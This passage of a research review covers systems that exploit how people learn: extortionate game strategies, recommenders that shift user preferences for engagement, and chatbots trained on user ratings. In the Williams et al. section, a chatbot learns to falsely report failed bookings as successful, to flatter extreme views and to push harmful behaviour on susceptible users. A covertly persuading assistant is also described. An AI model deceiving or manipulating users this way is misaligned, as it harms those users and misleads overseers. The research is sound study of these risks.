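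The recoveries didn't last long enough for people to break even. They finished 15 rounds behind on average, though the results varied so widely that perhaps three in ten finished ahead. Attention also mattered, since people who spent less than 0.6 seconds on a round did noticeably worse. The analysis left them out, so someone who taps through an app at that speed would probably be easier to exploit than the averages in these experiments suggest.

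In the prisoner's dilemma, changing habits doesn't help against an extortioner, because the extortioner isn't predicting anything. A player can refuse to cooperate, but this helps her only if the extortioner responds. The programs in both experiments never changed their rule, so students who punished them earned less. Human extortioners can also refuse to change when they have another source of income. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, some players could win a €10 bonus for outdoing others. Their partners often defected in response to extortion, and the extortioners earned less from the game than generous players did. But the bonus more than made up for this loss, and the extortioners did not become more cooperative.

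Punishment may work better on a program's designer than on the program itself. A company that tried both generous and extortionate programs on many customers would have found that generosity earned over 18% more under the conditions of the 2014 experiment. It would have found that extortion earned 30% more under the conditions of the 2016 experiment in which people knew they were playing a computer and played 500 rounds.

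The remaining defence is to leave, which none of these games allowed. Wang, Zhou and colleagues point out that people can't avoid extortion by a program without that option. It matters who has it. In one treatment of *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, the stronger player could replace a partner. Thirteen of the 29 stronger players became extortioners, and they earned 27.1 cents, while the others earned 22.1. The extortioners' partners earned 16.1 cents instead of 22.1, yet cooperated at least as often.

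## Simulations of recommenders that learn to change their users

In the button task and the games, people adapted their choices, but their goals stayed the same. A recommender system, the software that picks the next item in a news feed or video app, may also affect what people like. When the system's choices change what a user wants, the change is called an *induced preference shift*. If some tastes are easier to serve than others, a system can get more clicks by shifting users toward the easier ones. Most of this research uses simulated users because researchers can read their preferences directly, which isn't possible with real people.

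### The recommender's decision problem

Here the recommender is the strategist and the user is the learner. The problem has four parts in each round t:

- the state θ_t, which is the user's current preferences;
- the action a_t, which is the item the system shows;
- the reward r(θ_t, a_t), which measures engagement, for example 1 for a click and 0 otherwise;
- the transition P(θ_{t+1} | θ_t, a_t), which gives the chance of each possible set of preferences in the next round, after the user has seen the item.

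Training searches for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing items, that makes the expected total as large as possible:

E[r(θ_1, a_1) + r(θ_2, a_2) + … + r(θ_H, a_H)]

The horizon, H, is the number of rounds that count. If H is 1, the transition makes no difference, because no later reward counts. With a longer horizon, the system can raise the total reward by showing items that fit the user's preferences, or items that change those preferences so that the user clicks more later.

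A real system never observes θ_t. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) gives the example of two students who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. The system has identical records of the two, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics next. So preferences affect the reward even if the system doesn't represent them. A system could also learn to change preferences without representing them, since it only has to find that some sequences of items lead to more clicks than others.

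### A shift that pays off in two rounds

Suppose a user's preferences can be either broad or narrow, and start out broad. The system can show her varied news, which leaves her preferences unchanged, or an outrage story, which makes them narrow.

| Her preferences | Chance that she clicks varied news | Chance that she clicks an outrage story |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | 50% | 30% |
| Narrow | 20% | 90% |

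A system that plans for one round shows the user varied news, because she has a 50% chance of clicking on it and a 30% chance of clicking on outrage. Her preferences are the same in the second round, so it shows varied news again, for an expected total of 1.0 clicks. A system that plans for two rounds shows her outrage both times. Her chance of clicking is 30% in the first round and 90% in the second, for an expected total of 1.2 clicks, and no other plan does better. The system gives up 0.2 expected clicks in the first round to gain 0.4 in the second.

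She clicks more under the second plan, so the company would measure an improvement. But the two outrage stories are worth only 0.6 clicks by her original preferences, compared with 1.0 for the varied news.

With a longer horizon, a system can gain from attempts to shift a user's preferences that are less likely to work. Suppose the system tries an outrage story once and can tell whether it worked. With two rounds, the system gains on average only if the story works more than half the time. With ten rounds, it gains if the story works more than once in 18 attempts. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a general result for users who have two possible sets of preferences and cannot change back. If the average engagement after the change can be higher than the best average without it, every optimal policy will influence the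 user's preferences once the horizon is long enough.

A short horizon removes the incentive to change her preferences for later gain, but the system can still change them. If outrage stories had drawn 60% of her clicks from the start, the one-round system would have shown them and narrowed her preferences as a side effect.

### How selection can restore a long horizon

A system built with a short horizon can still behave as if it had a long one. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) simulated a news site whose recommender was a small neural network trained only to predict what each visitor would click. Each type of visitor had its own interests and a level of loyalty that set how often it visited. Showing a type of visitor an article made that type more interested in the topic, and raised or lowered its loyalty depending on how much the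 article interested it.

The researchers then added population-based training, a method for tuning networks. They ran twenty recommenders side by side and, every ten steps, replaced the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate fifth. Accuracy was still the measure of success, but a recommender that happened to have made its visitors more predictable now had a better chance of being copied.

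In 20 pairs of runs, this selection made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made visitors' interests drift faster and further, and the mix of visitors changed faster. Within a few hundred steps, a single type of visitor usually made up almost the whole audience. Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders of equal accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, drift was still greater with selection than with ordinary training, so better prediction alone doesn't explain the extra drift. Below 60%, selection was associated with less drift.

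Krueger and colleagues built the drift into the simulation, so their result measures only how much selection adds to it. A company would be running a similar kind of selection if it tried several versions of a feed on separate groups of users and kept the one with the best figures after a month.

### Profile, polarise, then satisfy

The simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans resembles the two-round example, but it has 30 rounds and the system isn't told in advance which user it is serving. The system recommends articles from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. One of the five simulated users, the "strong left" one, starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking either of the others. Each time a left-wing or right-wing user sees an article from the opposing side, their chance of clicking an article from their own side grows by a random factor,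 but never above 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule, which they describe as greatly simplified, on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

The recommender was a Q-learning program, so it used the kind of rule that psychologists use to describe human learners. It earned a point for each click and saw only how many articles it had shown from each source and how many of them the user had clicked. For left-wing users, it learned a strategy in three phases:

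1. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed mostly centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the user's leanings.
2. In the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing articles, which the user seldom clicked.
3. In the second half, it showed mostly left-wing articles, which the user now clicked more often.

Showing the strong-left user a right-wing article initially reduces expected clicks by about 0.3. If the user reaches the limit of 75%, each later left-wing article brings 0.35 more clicks than it would have at the start. Right-wing users got the same treatment with left and right swapped. The centrist user, whom nothing in the simulation could polarise, got centrist articles. The program used the same three phases on four users who were not in its training.

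A crude rule did about as well. It recommended at random for ten rounds, then kept to the source with the best click rate so far. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training kept converging on the manipulative policy although a less manipulative one earned a similar reward. But it also means that a company in this position could give up the manipulation at little cost. (The crude rule wasn't entirely harmless either, since about a third of its random articles would have come from the opposing side.)

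They call this kind of exploitation *user tampering* and also propose a test for it. A recommender tampers with its users if its policy differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. This resembles the earlier test of imagining that a person stops learning, except that here we imagine that her tastes stay fixed.

### How much engagement a shift can bring

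The long-horizon system gained much more in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022). The simulation represented each user's preferences as a direction on a circle, and everyone started near 130 degrees. In each of ten rounds, users picked an item from a list, usually one close to their preferences. Their preferences then drifted toward ones they expected the feed to serve well, based on what it had shown them. Users chose more consistently in some parts of the circle, so a system could gain more by moving them there.

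The researchers trained recommenders with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, to maximise either immediate or long-term engagement. They measured engagement by how well the chosen items matched users' preferences at the time. They also scored the items against the preferences users had started with, and against those users would have developed if the feed had shown items at random. The penalised versions in the table also received reward for these two scores.

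| Recommender | Engagement | Score by initial preferences | Score by random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short horizon, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-horizon one. But the items its users chose were, on balance, worth nothing when judged by their initial preferences. The short-horizon recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly.

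A learner model was enough to produce the shift. Carroll and colleagues fitted a neural network to 7,500 recorded histories of simulated users, then trained a long-horizon recommender on the network alone. When this recommender was tested on the simulated users themselves, its engagement was 6.40 and its score by their initial preferences was −1.24. The model's imperfections reduced engagement somewhat but didn't protect the users.

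A mathematical analysis in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) supports a similar conclusion. It assumes that when people see content, their tastes move toward it if they like it and away from it if they don't. Under this assumption, a recommendation policy can do well while learning very little about what people want, because it changes their tastes to match what the platform shows them.

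In all these simulations, the researchers decided that users' tastes would change and how. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to change users. The simulations show that ordinary training methods can find and use a shift in tastes that increases the system's reward, if one exists. They can't show how often such shifts are possible in real feeds, or how large they would be. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) notes that simulations let researchers explore hypothetical cases but depend on assumptions that may not hold outside them, while online experiments involve real people but usually run only for a short time.

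Real users may also resist in ways that these simulated users could not. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who ignore some recommendations to protect their opinions. In the long run, the recommendations stop affecting their opinions directly. Under some conditions, these users are better off even though they consume less content.

Researchers still train recommenders on simulated users. *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (2026) uses KuaiSim, which simulates a user's responses and when she leaves, to improve recommendations over a whole session. The researchers noticed that simulated clicks varied little between users, so a recommender may learn less about individuals from KuaiSim than from real people. The simulated user in *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) is closer to a learner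 model. When the researchers changed 5-star ratings in a user's history to 1-star ratings, her predicted response to the same new item also changed. They also used the model to compare policies by their total reward over ten rounds. If a simulated user's tastes depend on what she has seen, a policy can increase that total by changing her tastes as well as by satisfying them.

### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

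Language models can also learn to manipulate users if their training rewards user approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated a company that trains its chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. The chatbot talked to simulated users, and another language model rated its answers as those users would. The researchers then trained the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which made highly rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and repeated this cycle until the ratings stopped improving.

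Harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles. In one setting, the chatbot's ticket-booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see the failure. The chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. When users asked political questions, it learned to agree with their views, even extreme ones.

The setting closest to the recommender problem involved simulated users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience at first and could then rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to get better ratings later by leaving out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic to assume all users would react this way.

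They therefore also tested what happens when only a few users reward harmful answers. In a therapy setting, most simulated users had backgrounds suggesting independence and gave low ratings when the chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour. The rest had backgrounds suggesting gullibility or overdependence on the chatbot, and they rewarded it for the same encouragement. Even when the second group made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The same happened when these users were not described as gullible. The chatbot had no separate learner model, but it learned during training to recognise susceptible users from context.

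Two countermeasures had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples did little, even when they made up to 75% of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting it led the chatbot to stop lying about bookings and discourage people from booking instead, which would be harder to notice.

These conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. The researchers also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training was too unstable to produce significantly more harm. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence that a chatbot can gradually change one person over months than that it can treat susceptible people differently.

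The study by Williams and colleagues also had no real users. They argue that this matters less than it seems, because only a small minority would have to give the kind of feedback they simulated. But simulated users may also respond differently from real ones as a conversation goes on. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that human users were less sycophantic than the chatbots they talked to, while simulated users were more sycophantic than the chatbots from their first reply and became increasingly so. Such simulated users may be too easy to please, so training a chatbot on them could make manipulation look easier than it is.

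Later work also optimises language models for users' reactions. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) study models that compete for audiences and note growing interest in training on simulated users. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) replaces a single thumbs-up with predictions of several user behaviours over different periods. If a chatbot raises its overall score in an undesirable way, developers can see which of these behaviours raised it and reward or penalise each one separately.

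### Penalising the shift

Designers could change a recommender's reward so that shifting users pays less. Carroll and colleagues did this in the penalised versions in the table above. Their "penalty" is really a bonus for items that would also have suited other versions of the user:

reward = engagement now + ν₁ × score by initial preferences + ν₂ × score by random-feed preferences

The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the added terms count. In the two-round example, with only the term for initial preferences added, showing varied news twice scores 1.0 + 1.0ν₁ and showing outrage twice scores 1.2 + 0.6ν₁. The system leaves the user's preferences alone if ν₁ is above 0.5.

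With equal weights on all three terms, the long-horizon recommender's score, judged by users' initial preferences, rose from −0.08 to 6.21. Its engagement fell 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which was below that of the unpenalised short-horizon recommender. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but a company that earns money from engagement would probably disagree.

The method also needs a model that predicts how users' preferences will change, and a correct enough assumption about how preferences lead to choices. A company relying on the fitted network would have seen that the long-horizon recommender was worse without the penalty, but would have underestimated the damage. The network estimated that the unpenalised recommender would score 1.28 by users' initial preferences, when the true score was −0.08.

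### Removing the incentive to act through preferences

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a different change. An item can affect the reward directly, because the user clicks it, or indirectly, by changing her preferences and therefore her later clicks. Their method counts only effects that don't pass through her preferences. It scores each plan as if her preferences had followed a default course θ̄_t that doesn't depend on what the system shows:

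E[r(θ̄_1, a_1) + r(θ̄_2, a_2) + … + r(θ̄_H, a_H)]

The default can come from a trusted policy such as a random feed, from a rule for how preferences usually develop, or from holding her current preferences fixed. With the last option, the system in the two-round example scores the second round as if her preferences were still broad. Two outrage stories then score 0.3 each, for a total of 0.6, so the system shows varied news.

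Unlike a penalty, this method doesn't reward the system for keeping her preferences the same. If something outside the app narrows them, the system will start from her new preferences and show outrage stories. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot heading for an ice cream. A long path earns it 1 point and a short path would earn 10, but a person is blocking the short one. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. An agent trained with the new objective takes the long path, unless the person has already fallen in by accident, in which case it takes the short one.

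They tested the method in the news simulation by Krueger and colleagues, with ten types of user and ten types of article. All three defaults slowed the drift in users' interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and training took less than 15% longer. These drawbacks are much smaller than those of the penalty in the other simulation, although the two simulations had different users and measures of success.

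Users' interests still drifted somewhat. Even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. An accurate recommender shows people the same topics more often, so their interests drift faster even if it gains nothing from the drift. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say the method is safe only when preferences are *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing them are unlikely to do harm. Nobody knows how to prove that people's tastes are stable in this sense.

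The method also requires designers to decide which parts of the user's state are off limits and to estimate how those parts would have developed by default. Experiments alone generally can't provide such estimates over several rounds, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions. If they never update their model of the user's preferences, the recommendations become outdated. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of someone who becomes interested in politics on her own but still rarely sees political articles.

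### Shortening the horizon

The simplest remedy is to reward the system only for the next click. It then can't learn to accept a loss now for a gain later, unless something else in its training reintroduces long-term incentives. But a short horizon can cost a company a great deal. *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user, both of whom leave after the first item they dislike.

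| Always show | Type 1 likes an item | Type 2 likes an item | Average number of liked items per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | 95% | 10% | 9.55 |
| Category 2 | 79% | 81% | about 4 |

A short-horizon system chooses category 2, because an average user has an 80% chance of liking the next item. A long-horizon system chooses category 1, because it keeps users of type 1 for 19 liked items on average, which more than makes up for losing most users of type 2 immediately. The paper proves that such a gap between short-horizon and long-horizon systems can be arbitrarily large. In this example, the long-horizon system gains without changing anyone's preferences, though it serves half of the users very badly.

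A short planning horizon can also cause harm that a longer one would avoid. Clickbait gets more clicks at first, but it disappoints people and lowers their trust in later recommendations. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system planning one round ahead would keep showing clickbait, while one with a longer horizon would learn to avoid it. This problem was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

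It can also be hard to tell whether a system has a short horizon. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own previous choice. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point now and raises it by one point in the next round, so a program that maximizes only its current score should defect. Programs often learned to cooperate under population-based training, and a Q-learning program that gave no weight to the future did so in three of five runs. The Q-learning program tended to repeat its choices, so when it cooperated, it had usually cooperated in the round before. That earlier choice raised its score in the current round, which made cooperating look better than it was.

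To prevent this, the researchers regularly moved programs between copies of the environment, so that another program received the later benefits of each choice. The swapping worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation. When Farquhar and colleagues repeated that simulation, the swapping slowed drift at first, but it later improved accuracy and led to more drift.

*MONA* (2025) describes a way to keep some of the benefits of planning. Training still rewards each action only for its immediate results, but adds an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. In the two-round example, the overseer could give no credit for later clicks that result from narrower preferences. The system then has no incentive to pursue a plan whose value the overseer can't see. However, it can plan only as well as the overseer can judge, and it might still learn to mislead the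 overseer about a single action.

### What to compare a shift with

To penalise a shift, designers need to say how the user's preferences would have developed without the system. Carroll and colleagues' ideal baseline was a user who could see and consider all available content, but nobody can collect data from such a person, so they used a random feed instead. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, consider this unsatisfactory.

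A random feed can change people too. In the two-round example, it would show half of users an outrage story first, and those users would have narrow preferences in the second round. Scored by these supposedly natural preferences, showing outrage stories twice gets 0.9 clicks and showing varied news twice gets 0.85, so the comparison would favour the plan that shifts the user. Carroll and colleagues' formula also includes the user's initial preferences, which reverses the order here.

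One reply is that the baseline can be useful without being neutral. Carroll and colleagues treat it as a region that designers trust, and a large departure from it as a reason to investigate. This approach will sometimes penalise harmless or beneficial changes. The path-specific method depends even less on neutrality, because any default that the system can't influence removes the incentive to change users. With a random feed as the default, the system in the example still shows varied news first, since its choice doesn't affect how the second round is scored. But the default can still affect which items the system shows, so designers should choose it carefully.

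Ashton and Franklin mainly object that some people welcome a change in their tastes. For example, someone may dislike mushrooms but wish they didn't. A causal analysis can show that a recommender changed someone's preferences, but not whether that person welcomes the change. Holding people to their initial preferences could also prevent them from changing their minds.

In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found serious problems with all of them. The table describes five.

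| Which preferences count | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Those she has at each moment | Rewards moving her toward tastes that are easier to satisfy |
| Those she has at the end | Ignores any earlier objection to the change |
| Those she had at the start | Can lock her into old preferences |
| Those she would have had without the system | Gives no credit for helping her develop beyond them |
| All those she could come to have | May permit only doing nothing |

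The last objective lets the system act only if every version of the user would find the result at least as good as having no system. This allows clearly beneficial influence, but in the two-round example it rules out both plans if the user would see a different mix of stories without the system and her broad and narrow selves disagree about which is better. Carroll and colleagues accept that a situation without the system is hard to define. They argue that designers have more reason to be cautious about influencing people where it is especially hard to define.

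Ashton and Franklin would instead ask people about their meta-preferences, meaning which preferences they would like to have. A system could show a user what it has inferred about her tastes and let her correct it, or warn her before showing something likely to change her tastes, as film ratings warn viewers about content. But a recommender that follows meta-preferences could gain by changing them, and Ashton and Franklin leave open how easily it could.

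## Field evidence from feeds, games and chatbots

In the simulations, researchers wrote the rules for how tastes change, but nobody knows those rules on a real platform, and outsiders seldom know what the system's training rewards. A platform can exploit its users' learning only if they learn from what it gives them and its system plans around that. Each study below examines the users, the system, or what happens when researchers alter a feed or chatbot, but none covers all three.

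### Likes and the timing of posts

In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) tested whether people respond to likes as rats respond to food in a Skinner box, a cage with a lever that releases rewards. A rat presses the lever faster when its presses have been producing a lot of food. The researchers examined over a million posts by more than 4,000 people to see whether people post again sooner when their posts have been getting many likes.

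The theory weighs two costs. Posting again quickly takes effort, because there are pictures to take and upload. Waiting means missing likes that another post would have earned. In a simple version, the cost of leaving a gap of τ days between posts is

cost = C/τ + R̄·τ

where C is the person's effort cost and R̄ is roughly the number of likes she has been getting per day. The cost is lowest when τ = √(C/R̄). If C is 40, someone who averages 10 likes a day should post every two days, and someone who averages 40 should post daily. After each post, the model compares the likes with what she expected, then adjusts her estimate of R̄ and the gap before her next post. It resembles Q-learning, except that she learns a pace instead of the values of two options.

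Lindström and colleagues fitted this model to each of 2,039 Instagram users, who had posted 418 times on average. For about 70% of them, it explained the timing of posts better than a model in which each person posts at a steady pace regardless of likes. Past likes also helped predict the gap before the next post, even after accounting for earlier gaps. The same was true on three discussion forums, about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. The researchers included the forums because some people on Instagram post for money or have fake likes.

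A model that assumes people post at a steady pace is easy to outperform, and the records alone can't rule out other explanations. Someone who takes up a new hobby, for example, might post more often and also get more likes because the posts are more appealing, without learning anything from the likes. The researchers therefore also ran an experiment in which they controlled the rate of likes that 176 people received on a simulated social media site. The rate of likes affected how soon people posted again.

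Many users of real platforms therefore seem to learn from rewards, at least in how they time their posts. The likes in the records came from other users, but a platform decides who sees each post, which gives it some control over the reward schedule. It also has the data to fit such a model, which has only three parameters per person. The study doesn't show that any platform has used likes in this way.

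### What a betting company's models predicted

There is less evidence about what deployed systems plan for. YouTube has explored longer horizons for its recommender, but we can't tell from a long horizon alone whether a system gains by changing people or by serving them well.

A man known in court as RTM, who was a problem gambler at the time, sued Sky Betting and Gaming over its use of his data between 2017 and 2019. Computer Weekly's news report *High Court*, which quotes the January 2025 trial judgment, says the company kept around 500 behavioural data points on each customer and updated them continuously. Its marketing team used "propensity modelling" to estimate how likely a customer was to take a particular action, and tracked how customers responded to its campaigns. The judge called this "something of a continuous feedback loop".

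Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against 'parasitic' online ad profiling* describes some of the models, which predicted which customers would take up in-play betting (bets placed during a match) or bingo side games and flagged very active customers for better offers.

RTM's profile marked him as a high-value customer. The company's system for withholding marketing from at-risk customers never flagged him. According to the judgment, its financial triggers were set so high that someone of his modest means could not have reached them. Company witnesses accepted that some of the customers most attractive to the marketing team might also be those most at risk of harm.

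In *RTM v Bonne Terre* (2026), the Court of Appeal later set aside the ruling that the company was liable, and the case must go back to the High Court. The appeal was mainly about what counts as consent, but the court also corrected the factual account. The profiles used for direct marketing came mainly from customers' transactions, and there was no evidence that the company had used information from cookies, the small files that track browsing, for them. Transactions are probably more useful than cookie data for building a learner model, since a log of bets and their results is a history of choices and rewards.

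The company therefore had something close to a learner model, and its marketing responded to what customers did. But a propensity model can work without planning more than one step ahead, because an offer aimed at someone likely to accept it would succeed even if she learned nothing from it. To exploit her learning, the company would have to do something like give her free bets now because it predicted they would lead her to bet more next month. The published findings don't establish whether its models predicted effects that far ahead.

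They also don't establish how much the marketing cost RTM. He says that it made him gamble and lose more, but the trial judge left remedies for later. The direct marketing began about three months after he activated his account in April 2017. Comparing his losses before and after that point would be hard to interpret, because the Court of Appeal concluded that he had most likely ticked a box to receive marketing, and people may do that when they are already starting to gamble more.

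### Changing the order of a feed

A court can only reconstruct what happened to one customer. To find out whether a system changes people, researchers need to vary it at random. Platforms can do this easily, but outsiders have to build a copy of the platform or alter the feed on its way to the user.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe four experiments with nearly 9,000 people in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. On a site that imitated YouTube, they slanted the recommendations to create the "filter bubbles" and "rabbit holes" that critics describe. This changed what people watched but did not detectably polarise their attitudes.

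Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania, so the experiments are good evidence against large immediate effects but provide little evidence about drift over months. More importantly for this subject, they leave open the possibility that a platform that earns money from viewing could benefit from recommendations that change what people watch, even if nobody's politics change.

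In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) studied the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model picked out posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, and the researchers' software moved those posts up or down the feed in real time, which required no cooperation from X.

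Northeastern University reports that people who saw fewer of these posts ended up feeling about 2 points warmer toward the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt about 2 points cooler. The software reranked posts without removing any, and one of the researchers says participants basically couldn't notice the change.

Two points is a small change, but it came from only reordering some posts for ten days. The difference between ten days and 23 minutes may not explain why the two projects' results differ, because they used different platforms and material. They also measured different things, and someone can come to dislike the other party more without changing her mind about any policy.

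Neither project's system modeled the people it was influencing. Piccardi and colleagues' software evaluated posts, applied the same rule to everyone in a group, and was not rewarded for the result. The experiment shows that a feed's order can change how its users feel, but not that X's own ranking has this effect or that X's system predicts and uses it. A system optimized only for the next click could change people just as much as a side effect, like the short-horizon recommenders in the simulations.

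Separating the two would require comparing a feed that accounts for how each user's tastes will change with one that treats those tastes as fixed. If users drifted further under the first, planning would be the cause. Neither project made this comparison.

### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

A chatbot has more ways to influence someone than a feed does, because it can argue with her and choose its moment. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what this adds up to in everyday use. They built an assistant with web search, voice and the other usual features, running on two commercial-grade models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. Registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota used it for four weeks to get accustomed to it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into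 three groups:

- 1,422 people got an assistant with secret instructions to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening;
- 1,106 people kept the ordinary assistant;
- 632 people also kept the ordinary assistant, but at the end of the eight weeks had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

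The assistant's secret instructions were to raise basic income at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences, and only if an opening came up. Velez and colleagues chose this topic because few people have firm views on it and it fits into conversations about jobs, money and taxes. They paid participants in all three groups $4 for each week with at least ten conversations.

The table shows how far each method moved people toward the side the chatbot argued. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.

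| | Eight weeks of covert arguing | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for paying everyone $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the passages about basic income | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |
| Increase in the feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade, in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |

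The covert effect on overall opinion just passed the researchers' preregistered test for statistical significance, but the 1-point shift in support did not. The margin of error for that shift runs from about −2 to +4 points, so the true effect could be zero and is very unlikely to be near 21.

Participants also answered one question about basic income in each of seven weekly surveys. The covert group never differed detectably from the others. The gap also showed no clear sign of growing, though one would expect it to grow if small pushes had been accumulating.

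### Why the weeks added so little

This is in large part because the assistant rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It mentioned the subject in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it. More divisive topics would have offered even fewer openings, since only 0.3% of all conversations were about immigration and 0.04% were about abortion.

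After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had come across the subject. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested conversation topics about money on the home page. The share rose to 60% over the remaining three weeks. A company that controls the home screen can therefore create some of the openings it needs to influence people's views by first prompting them to talk about a subject.

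Scarce openings do not fully explain why covert persuasion had less effect than open conversation. Velez and colleagues estimated that the effect on people who received at least one covert argument was 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. They also used people's earlier conversations to predict who would give the assistant the most openings. The third of the group with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but were persuaded no more. This second test was imprecise, however, and its margin of error is wide enough to include differences as large as the whole average effect.

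Some of the influence may have worn off. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the last day before the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations. Among those who had one in the last seven days, it was 0.059. The researchers ran this comparison after seeing the data, and people with recent openings may differ from the rest, but an earlier trial on the same platform also found that the effect faded. Participants in that trial were paid to discuss social media with the assistant. Some got a version that secretly argued that social media is good for mental health, and others got a balanced version. The difference in opinion between the groups was 0.17 standard deviations at first, 0.10 after three weeks and 0.03 after nine weeks, when it was no longer statistically significant. If each push fades within weeks, a system that pushes only once or twice in two months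 can't accumulate much influence.

This also matters for the comparison between 1 point and 21, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately after it ended, while many of the covert arguments were weeks old by the final survey. They cancelled a follow-up planned for four weeks later because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the 21 points lasted. Other chatbot conversations have had lasting effects. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that participants were still less confident in their beliefs up to 21 days after a conversation.

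Even so, fading can't explain most of the gap, because the covert effect was less than a third of the open one even among people with an opening in the last day. A passing remark is a weaker argument than a whole conversation. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers, championship debaters and others, using 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, and the evidence suggested that their advantage came from supplying large amounts of information quickly. After coaching, the human experts could tie with an AI limited to human writing speed and length. An assistant limited to a sentence or two loses most of that advantage.

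### Whether the chatbot modelled its users

Velez and colleagues' assistant adapted to individuals in some ways. It argued against each person's initial view, or for a randomly chosen side if the person had none. It could also draw on a summary of preferences that some participants supplied from the AI they normally used. Like any chatbot, it tailored its replies to what the user had just said.

The assistant's instructions stayed the same for eight weeks, whatever a person answered in the weekly surveys. The paper describes no way for the assistant to work out which arguments had swayed that person. The assistant had no learner model and no plan that ran from one conversation to the next.

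The team did use an automated method to improve the wording of the instructions before the experiment. The method scored each version on how often and how naturally the assistant raised basic income, and on whether it did so equally often for both sides, but not on whether anyone changed their mind. By contrast, Dezfouli and colleagues trained their adversary in the button task directly on the outcome they wanted.

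The result is therefore strong evidence about the influence of a fixed, restrained instruction to slip in arguments, but much weaker evidence about a system that learns what works on each person. Such a system might be more persuasive because it could return to arguments the person had received well. But it would still need chances to make those arguments, and with an average of fewer than two persuasive conversations per person, it would have very little to learn from. Records of many other people could partly make up for the lack of data on each person, as they did in the button task.

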